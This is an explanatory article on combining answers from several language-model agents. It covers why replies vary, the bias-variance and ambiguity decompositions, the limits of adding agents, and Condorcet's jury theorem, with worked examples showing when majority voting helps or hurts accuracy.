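# Language-model agents as ensembles: when combining their answers reduces error and helps under distribution shift

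## What it means to treat several agents as one ensemble

In statistics and machine learning, an ensemble is a group of predictors that work on the same problem, together with a rule that combines their outputs into one. A random forest, for instance, is an ensemble of decision trees that vote. Since about 2022, engineers have also built ensembles from language models by asking several models the same question, or one model the same question several times, and merging the replies. They hope that mistakes that differ between replies will partly cancel, leaving the right answer, which many of the replies share. Combining more replies does not remove a mistake that all of them make.

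### Why one question gets several answers

A language model generates its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling routine picks one. Raising a setting called temperature makes the routine pick unlikely tokens more often, while at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Because the model computes these probabilities from all the text so far, one different pick early on can change the rest of the reply.

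A language model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time at temperature 0, but in practice its replies can vary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so replies can differ in wording without giving different answers. The variation arose because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend slightly on that order. Replies vary far more at ordinary temperatures. In the tests reported in *Quantifying non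 deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run at temperature 0.7 produced a new text. Builders can't always lower the temperature to 0, because some reasoning models don't accept that setting, according to *M-GATE* (2026).

An ensemble's usefulness depends on how often the answers themselves change. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 questions that most people find easy, asking each question six times. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on four tries at each of the four variants. Across all the models, roughly half of this kind of shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

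Statisticians call this the split between bias and variance. Variance is the spread of answers around their average, and bias is the error that remains after averaging over every random choice that produced the answer. Asking again can help only with variance, and some models have little of it left. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of prompts. No rule for picking among four of its answers could therefore gain more than 0.1 percentage points on those questions. For GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, the two figures were 74.8% and 85.4%.

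Prompt wording is another source of variation. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, moved by 18 to 29 points for three small open models, and GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark and 79% with an @ sign. An evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), found that paraphrasing prompts can also change which model performs better. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and swings of that size are probably rarer now, though they still occur. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, when one of the twelve best models failed on any of the four variants in a family, it usually failed on just one.

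Agents in an ensemble can also use different models, which know different things because they differ in size and training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models the same 3,076 medical exam questions with the same prompt at temperature 0. All twelve were right on 47.1% of the questions and all twelve were wrong on 3.5%. On roughly half the questions, some models were right and others were wrong, so the rule for combining their answers can determine whether the ensemble is right.

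### From a model to an agent to a panel

An agent is a language model, together with its prompt and any tools, that produces an answer or an action. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term in a fuller sense, in which the model runs inside a loop that plans, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, updates a memory and checks the outcome. The loop adds another source of variation, because two runs may search for different phrases and read different pages. A single call to a model with no tools also counts as an agent, and most experiments on combining agents use this simpler kind.

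A panel is a set of agents that answer the same question so that a combining rule can turn their answers into one. It can be a single-model panel, made of repeated samples from one model, or a mixed panel, made of different models.

Suppose five agents are asked how many syringes are in 17 boxes of 24. Three return the right answer, 408. The fourth miscalculates 17 × 4 as 58 and returns 398. The fifth miscalculates 17 × 20 as 240 and returns 308.

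One way to combine these is to average the numbers, which gives 386. That is wrong, and no agent proposed it. Averaging numbers makes sense for estimates, such as a price or a forecast, where being closer is better, and little sense for a sum that is either right or not. But it is also possible to average probabilities. Say each agent spreads its confidence over the three candidates like this:

| Agent | Its answer | Probability of 408 | Probability of 398 | Probability of 308 |
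|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 408 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 398 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 5 | 308 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average of the five | 408 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The panel's final answer is 408. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) computes such probabilities for multiple-choice questions from the scores each model gives the answer options.

A vote ignores confidence and counts each agent's answer once, which gives three votes for 408 and one for each of the other two answers. Here the vote and the averaged probabilities select the same answer, but they can disagree. If the first three agents had put only 0.55 on 408 and 0.45 on 398, the averages would be 0.39 for 408 and 0.43 for 398. Averaging would then select 398, while the vote would still select 408 by three to one to one.

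The remaining way is to give all five solutions to another model, which writes the final answer. In its instructions for arithmetic problems, *CONCAT* (2026) calls this model "the top decision-maker" and tells it to find "the most reliable answer" in the other agents' work and to give reasons. Such a model can redo the multiplication and find the slip in 17 × 4, which no vote can do. It can also wrongly conclude that the answer is 398, or give a number that no agent submitted.

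All three methods begin only after the agents have finished. The 2025 survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* uses a broader definition of ensemble, which includes routers that pick one model before any has answered and methods that merge several models' text piece by piece as they write. The reasoning about cancelling errors does not apply to a router because it produces only one answer.

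### Panels and teams

Many systems with several agents are not panels, including the Research feature of Anthropic's Claude, whose agents work as a team and divide a task. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, describes how one agent plans an investigation and others carry out parts of it.

The difference matters because ensemble theory applies only when there are at least two answers to the same question. If one agent looks up a company's revenue and another its headcount, neither can correct the other's mistake. Errors in a team tend to add up. If five steps in a chain each succeed 95% of the time, independently, the whole chain succeeds only 77% of the time.

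In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested a team, a panel, and a design in between. Their "sequential" design is a pure team, in which a planner splits the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. Their "ensemble" is a panel, in which several workers answer the whole question independently and a judge picks one answer. Their "parallel roles" design has two solvers who each attempt the full question, plus a fact extractor and a sceptic who do not. Ensemble theory applies to the two solvers, whose work overlaps, but not to the extractor or the sceptic. In any team, the theory applies only to the parts where more than one agent does the same work.

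### A short history

The idea goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority of jurors becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, provided that each juror is right more often than not and that they err independently.

Neural network researchers took up the idea two centuries later. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) begins its account with Hansen and Salamon, who in 1990 proposed training several networks on different subsets of the data. In 1996 Leo Breiman introduced bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the training set. His random forests of 2001 build on bagging.

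With language models, the variety in an ensemble can come from sampling one model repeatedly instead of training several models. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples multiple chains of reasoning and takes the majority answer. In 2023, researchers began to call the samples agents and let them interact, for instance in debates. Li, Zhang and colleagues returned to plain sampling and voting in *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), using up to 40 samples. They named their method Agent Forest after the random forest.

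Each tree in a random forest learns from a somewhat different sample of the data, so a false pattern in one tree's sample may be missing from another's. Forty answers sampled from one language model, by contrast, all come from the same training run, so anything false the model learned can affect all of them and counts as bias. In a panel of different models, the same falsehood may be peculiar to one model, and the others can outvote it. Whether a mistake can average out therefore depends on which random choices are made anew for each member of the panel.

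### Two ways in which the world can move

A builder usually picks the agents and the combining rule by testing them on questions with known answers. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tuned on and the data it receives in use. It comes in two kinds, and an assistant that tells people whether they qualify for a housing benefit could face both.

Suppose the assistant's developers tested it on questions in standard English, and then claimants start writing in broad Scots. The eligibility rules for income and savings stay the same. This is a diversity shift, also called covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input does not.

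Now suppose the government raises the savings limit after the model's training. Claimants write as they always did, but the right answers to some of their questions have flipped. This change in the relation between inputs and right answers is called correlation shift, or concept shift. Both kinds of shift can happen at once.

A panel will probably cope better with the dialect than with the new limit. Agents that handle Scots imperfectly may misread a sentence in different ways, so their errors can cancel. Agents that all learned the old limit will give the same outdated answer, and their agreement will make it look certain. Adding an agent that can look up the current rule would fix this, but that agent would be enough on its own, because the improvement comes from the new information rather than from combining answers.

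### What to compare a panel with

A claim that the panel does better means little without a baseline. The usual three are the panel's average member, its best member, and one model given the same budget as the whole panel.

Wood and colleagues restate a 1994 result of Krogh and Vedelsby that the plain average of an ensemble's answers never has a larger squared error than its members have on average. In the syringe example, the averaged answer of 386 misses by 22, a squared error of 484, while the five agents' squared errors average 2,020. But three of the five agents had no error, so the ensemble did worse than most of its members. The guarantee also does not extend to votes. If two of five agents are right and the other three agree on a wrong answer, the members score 40% on average on that question and the vote scores zero.

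A majority vote can do worse than its best member, since weaker agents can outvote a stronger one. *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* works out when this happens with one strong voter and two weaker ones whose errors are independent. With accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, for example, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is above the average member's 76.7% but below the best member's 90%. If the weaker two are each 80% accurate instead, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, more often than any single member.

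The twelve medical models gave much the same result as the weaker trio. Their accuracies averaged about 81.6%, while the vote of all twelve reached 88.0% and the best single model scored 88.3%. Nananukul and Kejriwal could not distinguish the gap between the vote and the best model from chance, and polling all twelve cost 10.2 times as much as asking the best one. A committee of four reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best model, but they found it by trying every possible committee on the same questions they used to score it. Choosing the best single model also involved some hindsight, because the top four models were too close to separate on any of the benchmarks and someone choosing in advance might have picked another.

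The equal-budget baseline is a single model given all the money or computing that the panel uses. The panel has to divide that budget among its agents, so each one can do less reasoning. Tran and Kiela compared the two on questions that require chaining several facts, and capped the number of tokens each system could use for reasoning. Averaged over four models and two question sets, a single agent with 1,000 tokens got 41.8% right and the panel got 33.3%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent got 42.6% and the panel 42.0%, which suggests that the panel had done worse mainly because its agents had too few tokens. Their panel also relied on a judge to pick the answer, so the result is weaker evidence about panels that vote.

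The extra token budget can instead go to repeated samples from one model, which gives some of the error cancellation without any weak members. This baseline is hard to beat, but a mixed panel can do it. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026), panels with a purpose-built combining rule outperformed repeated sampling of the best single model by 1.8 to 4.3 points in four combinations of models, at a comparable token budget. The best single model was chosen in hindsight, which favored the baseline and makes the panels' gain more impressive.

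When another model writes the final answer, its score without help is a fourth possible baseline, but it can be misleading. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) reports this comparison on 200 questions. The final model scored 46.5% alone, 41.5% after reading the answers of three weaker agents, and 62.0% after reading those of three stronger ones. The stronger panel therefore raised the score by 15.5 points, but showing the final model only one of the strong answers raised it to 55.3%, so more than half of the gain came from access to a good agent rather than from having several. These figures don't include the score of the panel's strongest member answering alone, which a builder who already pays for that member would want to see first.

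## How much error averaging can remove

When agents answer with numbers or probabilities, we can use simple algebra to calculate exactly how much error averaging removes. We can also calculate the minimum error that remains, however many agents the panel has.

### The gain equals the spread

Suppose several agents estimate the same number. Each agent's error is the difference between its answer and the panel's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Square each agent's error and take the mean over the panel. The cross-terms cancel, because the differences from the average add up to zero, and this leaves

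average squared error of the agents = squared error of their average + spread

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the answers from their average. Moving the spread to the other side gives the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), derived for neural networks:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the agents − spread

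In the syringe example, the spread is 1,536, which is exactly the gap between the agents' 2,020 and the panel's 484.

The spread can't be negative, so the error of the averaged answer is never larger than the agents' average error. The identity also holds for unequal weights, as long as they are positive and sum to one, but the upper bound is then the weighted average of the agents' errors.

Wood and colleagues point out that this identity requires both squared error and a mean, so it is a mistake to cite it, as people often do, as the reason all ensembles work. Say three agents estimate 10, 10 and 40, and the truth is 40. Their squared errors average 600. The mean of their answers is 20, with a squared error of 400. The median is 10, with a squared error of 900, so a panel that takes the median does worse here than its members do on average.

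Computing the spread doesn't require knowing the right answer. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data for five networks. Starting from a single example, they repeatedly drew 800 random inputs and added the one on which the networks disagreed most. These networks had clearly lower error than networks trained on randomly chosen examples. Someone building a panel could likewise use the spread to decide which questions to send to a human expert. The agents' average squared error is always at least as large as the spread, but it can be large even when the spread is narrow, because the agents may agree on a wrong number.

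### Why more agents stop helping

The ambiguity decomposition applies to one set of answers. Predicting how well a panel will do before running it requires the expected error, which *Generalization error of ensemble estimators* (Ueda and Nakano, 1996) expresses in terms of bias, variance and covariance.

If the same kind of panel answers one question repeatedly, with fresh random choices each time, the panel's average answer varies from run to run around a long-run average. The expected squared error of that answer is its squared bias plus its variance. Forecasts also have noise in the outcome itself, which no panel can remove and which the sums below leave out.

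The variance of a mean of m answers is the sum of all the agents' variances and all their covariances, divided by m². A covariance measures how far two agents' answers rise and fall together from run to run. If every agent has variance v and every two agents have correlation r, each covariance is rv. There are m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, so the variance of the mean is

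(mv + m(m − 1)rv) / m² = rv + (1 − r)v/m

Only the part with m underneath shrinks as the panel grows.

Suppose the agents estimate how many days a building job will take. Their answers are 5 days too high on average, each with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 days), and the correlation between any two agents is 0.4. One agent has an expected squared error of 5² + 100 = 125. Averaging nine agents reduces this to 25 + 40 + 60/9, or about 72. Adding more agents shrinks only the last term, so the error can't fall below 65, which is the squared bias of 25 plus the shared variance of 40.

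The first few agents provide most of the gain. Two agents bring the error down to 95 and three bring it to 85, while forty only bring it to 66.5. Averaging m agents removes a fraction 1 − 1/m of the error that averaging can remove. Lowering the correlation soon helps more than adding agents. With nine agents, cutting r from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the error from about 72 to about 63, which is lower than any number of agents could reach at r = 0.4.

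### Bias and variance depend on what is drawn afresh

In classical statistics, variance usually means how much the answer would change if the model were retrained on new data. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead kept each model fixed and varied only the random sampling of answers and, on multiple-choice tests, the worked examples in the prompt.

They then tested averaging directly by collecting 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to every question in GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. Each answer gave a probability for each option, and they averaged these probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, and bias did not change. This matches the formula with r = 0, because samples from one model are independent given the model and the question. The same arithmetic applies to models newer than o4-mini, which dates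 from 2025, but the amount of variance to remove differs.

In the same experiments, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer, so averaging may remove a larger share of the error on those questions. Averaging is much less practical for agents that act in the world, because they can't repeat an irreversible action and average the results.

A mixed panel adds another source of randomness, the choice of model. The law of total variance splits the variance of an answer into a between-model part and a within-model part. The between-model part is the variance of the models' long-run averages, and the within-model part is the variance of samples around their own model's average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same law to separate variance between test questions from variance between samples.

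In the building example, let the between-model variance be 40 and the within-model variance 60. If someone picks one model at random and samples it repeatedly, any two answers share that model's peculiarities, so their correlation is 40/100, which is one way r could be 0.4. The table shows the expected squared error of panels that use the same number of calls, assuming the models are drawn independently from a large pool.

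| Panel | Squared bias common to the pool | Between-model part | Within-model part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 25 | 40 | 60 | 125 |
| One model, nine samples | 25 | 40 | 6.7 | 71.7 |
| Three models, three samples each | 25 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 45.0 |
| Nine models, one sample each | 25 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 36.1 |

The within-model part of the error depends on the total number of answers, and the between-model part depends on the number of models. Error from a misconception that only one model has belongs to the between-model part, so it shrinks as models are added to the panel. Error from a misconception that the whole pool shares is part of the 25, which adding models does not reduce.

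The table overstates the advantage of mixed panels because its single model is picked at random, and builders don't choose that way. If they test models and find one whose answers are only 2 days off on average, nine samples from it have an expected squared error of 4 + 6.7 = 10.7, compared with 36.1 for nine assorted models.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), differences between models accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in scores, on average. Seven models from different companies scored 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and climate risk, using the same instructions at temperature 0. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from differences between the calls that the models agreed on, 33.4% from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2% from differences between models that varied from call to call.

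Averaging the seven models works better for ranking the calls than for scoring them. A model that scores every call too high raises all the averages equally, so the ranking doesn't change. Only the 32.2% share of the variance affects the ranking, and averaging divides it by seven. With these average shares, the fraction of ranking-relevant variance that reflects the calls rises from 0.52 for one model to 0.88 for seven. For the scores themselves, the fraction rises from 0.34 to only 0.79. Boustanifar and Mansouri set a threshold of 0.80, which the seven-model average met on ten of the 13 measures for ranking but on only five for the scores themselves.

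The study used cheap models available in November 2025. Frontier models disagreed less, though a substantial gap remained. The study also had no correct answers to compare against, so if all seven models made the same mistake about a call, it counted as agreement.

Comparisons with human ratings can reveal such shared mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats a set of ratings as a direction in space and measures the angle between the models' ratings and people's, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. Going from one model to an average of five cut the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees, but the average was approaching a pattern the models shared, which differed from the human one. On two subjective criteria, extrapolating to an unlimited number of models gives angles of 66.5 and 64.6 degrees, slightly worse than the 64.4 and 63.8 degrees for a single additional human rater. In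 the terms of the table, those models have a substantial common bias, and adding more of them would not reduce it.

### When biases cancel

The bias in Ueda and Nakano's formula is the bias of the panel's average answer, so one averages the agents' signed biases and then squares the result. If one model is 8 days too high on average and another is 6 days too low, their mean is 1 day too high. The panel's squared bias is then 1, while the two models' individual squared biases average 50. If the second model is instead 6 days too high, the panel's squared bias is 49, so averaging barely reduces it.

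Wood and colleagues call the reduction (49 in the first case, 1 in the second) the disparity between the models. The disparity is zero for repeated samples of one model with the same prompt, because the samples all have the same long-run average.

The earnings calls include a case of opposite biases. For one of the 13 measures, each model had to count specific items, such as names and dates, and divide by the total number of words. DeepSeek's and Qwen's word counts were about a tenth of the true number, and OpenAI's was more than twice the true number. DeepSeek's responses said it had divided the number of characters by 4.5.

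Suppose a transcript has 3,900 words, roughly the average length. If one model reports 390 words and another reports 7,800, their mean is 4,095, which is close only because one model happened to count far too low and the other far too high. If a third model also reports 390, the mean drops to 2,860. It would be better to count the words with ordinary software. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true counts, the average correlation between the models' rankings on this measure rose from 0.23 to 0.47.

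A builder needs some questions with known answers to learn the direction of a model's bias. Two models from different companies may be wrong in opposite directions, or they may have learned the same error from the same web pages.

### Probabilities and right-or-wrong answers

For probabilities, a common measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the right answer. It punishes confident mistakes severely. Wood and colleagues show that cross-entropy has an exact decomposition like the one for squared error, with the same form:

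expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

Here bias and variance are averages over the individual agents, and diversity is the expected spread of their answers around the combined answer. In the building example with nine agents, diversity is about 53, and 125 − 53 gives 72, as before.

However, each loss needs its own kind of average. Cross-entropy needs the normalized geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the m agents' probabilities for each option, taking the m-th root, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Wood and colleagues give an example with two agents whose probabilities for an event are 0.70 and 0.97. The normalized geometric mean is about 0.90, and the ordinary mean is 0.835.

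| | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two agents | 0.194 | 2.355 |
| Geometric mean | 0.109 | 2.271 |
| Ordinary mean | 0.180 | 1.802 |

The geometric mean improves on the average agent by 0.085 whether or not the event happens, so its gain depends only on how the agents disagree. The ordinary mean gains 0.013 if the event happens and 0.553 if it doesn't. It never does worse than the average agent, but calculating its gain requires knowing the outcome.

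Splitting measured cross-entropy into bias and variance can mislead when each sample names only one option, because software may treat that answer as nearly certain. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that the calculation then assigns a question's entire error to variance whenever the most common answer is right, even if the model errs only once in a hundred samples. A variance share close to 100% may therefore come from a model whose answers hardly vary. The o4-mini experiment avoided this problem by having the model give a probability for every option.

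Similar decompositions exist for a family of losses called Bregman divergences, which includes squared error, cross-entropy and a loss for counts. Wood and colleagues left open whether any other losses have one. Heskes (2025) proved in *Bias-variance decompositions* that essentially none do, apart from Bregman divergences with the answers expressed on a different scale. Absolute error and right-or-wrong scoring therefore have no clean split into bias and variance.

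Absolute error is convex, so it at least keeps the basic guarantee that the loss at the average of two answers is never more than the average of their losses. Mattei and Garreau (2023) proved in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that, for convex losses, adding members never raises the expected loss of a plain average. Their proof requires the members to be interchangeable, meaning that nobody knows in advance which is better, so it doesn't cover adding a model known to be worse than the rest.

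The guarantee doesn't extend to votes because right-or-wrong scoring isn't convex. Wood and colleagues consider a panel that splits 60 to 40 between two options. Compared with the average agent, voting lowers the error rate by 40 points if the majority is right and raises it by 40 points if the minority is right, even though the disagreement is the same in both cases. With any other combining rule, the gain or loss also depends on which option is right.

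Mattei and Garreau averaged the predictions of an increasing number of randomized versions of a network that distinguishes melanomas from harmless growths. As the number grew, accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on those it would get wrong, with no clear trend overall. Cross-entropy improved on both groups. A larger ensemble can therefore give better probabilities without giving more right answers.

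Some work on language models overlooks this difference. Tekin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the bias-variance-covariance formula to argue for choosing models with weakly correlated errors, but they train their system with a reward for right answers, which the formula doesn't cover. The evidence for their idea is therefore experimental. The system beat the best single model in its pool by up to 8.48%, so the idea may well be a good one.

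### Why "maximize diversity" is the wrong aim

The decompositions subtract diversity from the error, so more diversity reduces the ensemble's error as long as the individual errors do not increase. Krogh and Vedelsby stated this condition just before writing "We want the networks to disagree!", but it is hard to meet.

If an agent that is exactly right is joined by one that always answers 20 too high, the spread of their answers, measured as variance, rises from 0 to 100. Their averaged answer is 10 too high, a squared error of 100. This is 100 less than the average member's squared error of 200, but the first agent alone had no error. The added spread offsets only half of the increase in the members' average error. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of 15 models' forecasts, avoids part of the confusion between spread and useful diversity by defining diversity as weakly correlated errors.

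Turning up the temperature can have a similar effect. Suppose it doubles the within-model variance in the building example from 60 to 120 without changing any model's average answer. For nine samples of one model, the diversity rises from about 53 to 107. The expected squared error of a single answer rises by a larger amount, from 125 to 185, so the panel's error rises from about 72 to 78.

Wood and colleagues found the same trade-off in trained ensembles. On images of handwritten digits, ensembles of small neural networks were much more diverse than ensembles of larger ones, but they did worse because the larger networks had less bias and variance. The squared correlation between diversity and the ensemble's gain over its average member was above 0.99 when only the number of members changed. It was about 0.59 when the researchers varied the depth of ten decision trees, which changes the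 quality of each tree. Diversity is a reasonable way to choose between panels whose agents are equally good, but a panel of weak agents can easily be more diverse than a panel of strong ones.

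## When a majority vote beats a single answer

Averaging agents' numerical answers never does worse than the average agent, but taking a majority vote can. A vote helps when agents are more likely to give the right answer than any other, and it hurts when some wrong answer is more likely. The oldest result about this, Condorcet's jury theorem, covers questions with two possible answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

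Suppose an odd number of voters each choose one of two answers, and each has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions for this theorem as equal competence, reliability (p above one half), independence, one vote from every voter, and exactly two options.

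If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The table gives results for larger panels, with those for 51 and 101 votes taken from *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001).

| One voter | 3 votes | 9 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes |
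|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 7% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 56% | 58% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 93% | 98% |

Adding two voters to an odd panel changes the outcome only if the panel was split by a single vote and both new voters vote against the leading answer. If voters are each right 60% of the time, going from one to three corrects a wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144 and overturns a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096, so accuracy rises by 4.8 percentage points. One-vote splits are rarer in bigger panels, so later pairs add less. Adding a single voter to an odd panel doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties.

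The theorem guarantees less when voters differ in accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a very large panel still becomes reliable if its members are right more than half the time on average, but adding voters doesn't always improve its accuracy. For example, adding two voters with 70% accuracy to one with 90% can make the majority vote less accurate than the best voter alone.

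A majority is also more likely to be right when its lead is larger. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026), 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but after an 8–6 vote the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. Each vote of lead multiplies the odds in the majority's favor by 0.7/0.3, so a lead of two gives odds of about 5.4 to 1. Only the lead matters, so a 2–0 vote gives the same odds as an 8–6 vote.

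Some dissent is normal even in an excellent panel. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two advisers will disagree with the rest about 61% of the time. Anyone who shows users the individual votes should probably explain this, or users may distrust a reliable answer.

### When there are more than two answers

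Most questions people ask language models have many possible wrong answers, so the usual rule is a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins even with less than half the votes. List and Goodin proved that the jury theorem extends to this case. If each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer is the most likely to win, and its probability of winning approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

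An agent can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth asking repeatedly. The benefit of voting depends on the gap between how often the agent gives the right answer and how often it gives its most common wrong one. Each row below describes an agent that is right 40% of the time, and the last three columns give the probability that the right answer wins outright.

| Wrong answers and their probabilities | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes |
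|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 0.60 | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| Two, at 0.35 and 0.25 | 41% | 61% | 69% |
| Three, at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 | 51% | 77% | 87% |

Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on accuracy. Arithmetic slips tend to scatter over many different numbers, which makes it easier for the correct answer to win. A common misconception or a tempting wrong option in a multiple-choice test can draw most of the wrong votes to one answer.

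### Competence has to hold question by question

The jury theorem can predict an accuracy that is far too high if p is set to an agent's average score on a test, because the questions differ in difficulty. For example, with a score of 65% and nine votes, it predicts 83% accuracy.

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the agent is right with probability 0.8 on 70% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 30%. A single sample has an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. Majority voting raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second.

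| Votes | Easier questions | Harder questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 70.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| 25 | above 99.9% | 1.7% | 70.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy peaks at nine votes and then declines. Beyond that point, more votes can add at most 1.4 points to the overall score through the easier questions, but can take away up to 3.0 points through the harder ones. As the number of votes grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the agent's most common answer is right. A builder can estimate this limit by sampling each of a few hundred test questions perhaps twenty times and counting how often the most common answer is right.

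The average is the wrong number to use because of the independence condition. Repeated samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, but not over a whole test, where one wrong sample suggests that the question is hard and that the next sample on it will be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Looking at one question at a time makes independence plausible, but the voters will then be wrong more often than right on some questions.

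The same entry gives a condition under which accuracy can't fall as votes are added. For every distance from one half, questions that far above it must be at least as common as questions that far below it. The example breaks this condition because it has questions at 0.3 and none at 0.7. (Correlations between different models are a further problem, which needs its own measurements.)

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out where the peak lies. Let a share s of two-option questions have accuracy a, above one half, and let the rest have accuracy b, below it. When accuracy rises and then falls, the best number of votes is about

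2 × ln[s(2a − 1) / ((1 − s)(1 − 2b))] / ln[b(1 − b) / (a(1 − a))]

For the example this gives 9.2, so nine votes. The opposite pattern can occur when the easier questions are only slightly easy and the harder ones are very hard, as with accuracies of 0.65 and 0.1. A few votes can then lower the score and many votes raise it again, because accuracy on the hard questions quickly falls close to zero while accuracy on the easier ones rises slowly.

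Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall in practice. They had GPT-3.5 assign one of four verdicts to each of 500 factual claims, and varied the number of calls per claim from 2 to 1,000. On one claim the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so voting made the final verdict reliable. On another it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so enough votes always produced the wrong verdict.

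Somewhat newer models show the same split. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) sorted questions from GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, by how often a model got them right. On a group that GPT-4.1 nano answered correctly about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points. On the hardest group for GPT-4.1 mini, voting lowered accuracy from about 5% to essentially zero.

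Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models 64 times each on every one of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Voting lowered the probability of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. On a question that a model gets right one time in ten, voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points, while on a few questions it raised accuracy by as much as 66 or 70 points.

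Whether this counts as a failure depends on the use. Voting still makes sense for someone who wants the most correct answers overall, although 64 calls is a lot of compute for a gain of 3 or 4 points. It is more worrying when the goal is to avoid confident mistakes on hard questions, because if a model gets a question wrong most of the time, voting makes it wrong nearly always. Bahuguna tried using two signals that take little compute to decide which questions to put to a vote, but neither gave noticeably better accuracy than voting on all of them.

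### What voting did for earlier models

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) argued in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that several valid lines of reasoning often lead to the right answer, while faulty ones are less likely to lead to the same wrong answer. To test their method, self-consistency, they showed each model a few worked examples, sampled 40 solutions per question and counted only the final answers. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

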